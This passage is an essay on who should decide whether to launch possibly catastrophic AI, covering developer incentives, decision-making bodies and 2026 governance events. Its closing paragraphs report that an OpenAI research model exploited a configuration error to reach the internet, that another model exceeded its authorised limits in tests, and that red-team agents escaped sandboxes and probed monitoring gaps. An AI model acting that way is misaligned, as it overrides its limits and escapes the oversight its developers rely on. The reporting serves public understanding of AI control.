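The excuse is more tempting when launching brings private rewards. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone who must choose between deploying the largest model yet and trying to call the project off. They think the model has a 1% chance of threatening humanity, but calling it off would badly damage their career. Suppose they would lose a tenth of what their career is worth to them. They would then stop only if they valued humanity's future at least ten times as much as their career, and many people who care about humanity don't value it that much.

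A customer can face the same problem on a smaller scale. In another of the article's examples, a customer can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The customer believes such AI systems are gradually taking power away from humans, but hires the AI lawyer because it is cheaper and one person's choice hardly affects this trend.

A rough calculation shows how private gain combines with the excuse that a rival would launch anyway. An executive with 40 years left who launches at a 5% risk gives up two years of expected life. If a rival has a 90% chance of launching at the same risk anyway, the executive's own launch adds only half a percentage point of risk, which shortens his expected life by about 73 days. He would gain by launching if he valued the money and fame more than those 73 days, even without counting the longer life that a success might bring. The same added risk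 means 40 million more expected deaths among everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares think such incentives explain only part of what developers do. They put more weight on developers' optimism about untested plans and on a culture that has become used to enormous risks. They note that structural engineers generally aim for a chance of serious failure below one in 100,000 over a bridge's first 50 years, whereas AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They admit they are partly guessing about other people's psychology, and they are committed opponents of the companies.

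People who think a technology is too dangerous to build usually don't build it, so those who end up able to press the button are likely to be more optimistic, or more willing to take risks, than those who stayed away. We can infer this without knowing anyone's private thoughts. In 2015, some people already expected superintelligence to be very hard to control, and none of them founded OpenAI.

Recent events give some evidence that the leading companies mean what they say about the race. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. In November Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable (Business Standard). Amodei also asked Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to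 90 days (*‘Beyond our control’*, The Business Times). Anthropic's willingness to wait alone, and to wait longer if its rivals must do the same, is what we would expect if it were making the argument sincerely.

### Who could have the authority

A vote among the actors able to launch the technology would reduce the errors described above, but Bostrom and colleagues see two objections to relying on that alone. It would leave out everyone else whom the launch affects. It would also exclude people who could have built the technology but chose not to because they thought it harmful, which would bias the vote towards launching. However, a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote, because it is asking the others to accept a sacrifice that it refuses to make.

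Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that a decision-making process for superintelligence would need to combine wisdom with technical understanding, act quickly and adapt its rules to new circumstances. They also discuss consent, participation and accountability, and warn that advanced AI might undermine all of these. The table compares five possible decision-makers by whom they represent, what they know and whether they can enforce a refusal.

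| Decision-maker | Represents | Knows | Can enforce a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its owners and managers | Most about its own system | Only against itself |
| National government | Its own citizens, at best | What developers disclose and its own testers find | Within its borders |
| Referendum | Voters in one country | What voters learn from the campaign | Through a government |
| Citizens' assembly | A random sample of the public | What members learn from experts | Through a government |
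| International agreement | The countries that sign | What governments share and inspectors find | If the countries able to build the technology comply |

Developers' knowledge is a good reason to consult them but not to let them decide, because knowing how likely a catastrophe is doesn't tell anyone how large a risk other people should bear. Their values may also be unusual. Few voters would choose a representative who was unsure whether human extinction would be bad, yet Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking "is it so bad?" about a future in which AI kills us all.

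An elected government can represent its citizens, punish companies that disobey and control large data centres on its territory. But the United States government represents only about 4% of the world's population. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger from superintelligence. They conclude that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits. She would still have no vote in American elections.

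The curse also arises among countries, because if each government decides separately, the most optimistic one decides for the world. One country's refusal still helps, especially if the leading companies are based there, but only until developers elsewhere catch up.

Referendums give many more people a direct say, but a yes-or-no vote on a particular system would soon be out of date, and most voters could not judge the technical evidence. It might be better to ask them how much risk to accept, which is a question of values. They could set the limit in advance, as Kent wanted for physics experiments, and independent experts could then estimate a system's risk and decide whether it met the limit. The experts' disagreements would still matter a great deal.

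In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people spend weeks or months hearing evidence and discussing it before making recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly can be fairly small and still reflect the population. If 60% of people would refuse a launch after hearing the evidence, a random group of 100 would have less than a 2% chance of producing a majority in favour. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn from the whole world would include about 40 Americans. The sample is fair only if the people invited agree to come. Governments can also ignore the result.

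Superintelligence could make both kinds of public decision less trustworthy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If a developer used such a system to campaign for the system's launch, a large majority in favour would be weak evidence of real consent. The public would therefore have to decide before the system was available, or have an equally capable adviser with no stake in the result.

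An international agreement comes closest to representing everyone in danger and could close off places developers might move to. It is also slow, and if every country had to agree, any one of them could block it. An agreement among the few countries able to build superintelligence would be quicker and easier to enforce. The United States and China would be the obvious members, but together they have only a little over a fifth of the world's people. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest either building institutions that can decide quickly or slowing development so that slower institutions can keep up. A pause gives more people time to take part in the decision, so it may be useful even if it produces little safety research.

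None of the five is adequate alone, but they need not all have the same power. Developers could keep the right to refuse a launch, as any engineer should, without the right to approve one. A government could stop a launch temporarily on its own, while going ahead would require the support of several countries and an independent finding that the risk is below an agreed limit. People who want the technology could fairly insist that a refusal expire unless someone renews it with reasons, since a permanent ban would be very hard to undo.

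### Who decides now

A public statement from October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable (the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Its supporters include Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser (Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

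The statement does not specify who would determine that either condition had been met. Public support could mean 51% of Americans or a large majority of the world's population, and one could exist without the other. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites a poll, which it attributes to the organisers, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. This is evidence of support for the ban, but it doesn't settle whose support, or how much, would be enough to lift it.

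In practice, the companies still make most of these decisions themselves. Anthropic's safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported at the time. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which in effect made the prospect of someone else going ahead a reason not to pause.

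Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next main training run by six weeks anyway. Amodei called this a very substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company continued smaller-scale research, which he expected to recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market flotation on 19 November, so it now has many more shareholders who might object to a long pause. Its shares rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement, but they had fallen the week before, and one day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year's delay.

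OpenAI's pauses show how little control outsiders have. The company suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after making the decision. Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

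During the September pause, OpenAI had its own AI agents attack its defences. They found ways to escape from isolated environments and reach the internet, and the company repaired the flaws. It said the agents had found no route that they could trivially use while hiding their activity from monitors. Meanwhile, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Outside experts could examine the company's systems, but they could not make it delay the restart until they had checked the repairs.

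OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind faster ones. The agreements so far are weak. At the end of September six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord covering internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment, which may matter to a business that depends on public trust but is minor compared with the rewards of beating its competitors.

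The European Union has stronger legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it doesn't comply. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. The model that escaped its restrictions at OpenAI in September was an internal one, so a power to withdraw products would not have helped. If a system is capable of killing everyone, the decisive moment may come during training or when a company first uses it internally.

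Amodei's proposals for American law would cover these earlier stages. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that proved too dangerous. He also wants the government to be able to halt development temporarily. The Business Times reports that the Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. At the start of December, these proposals did not yet bind any company.
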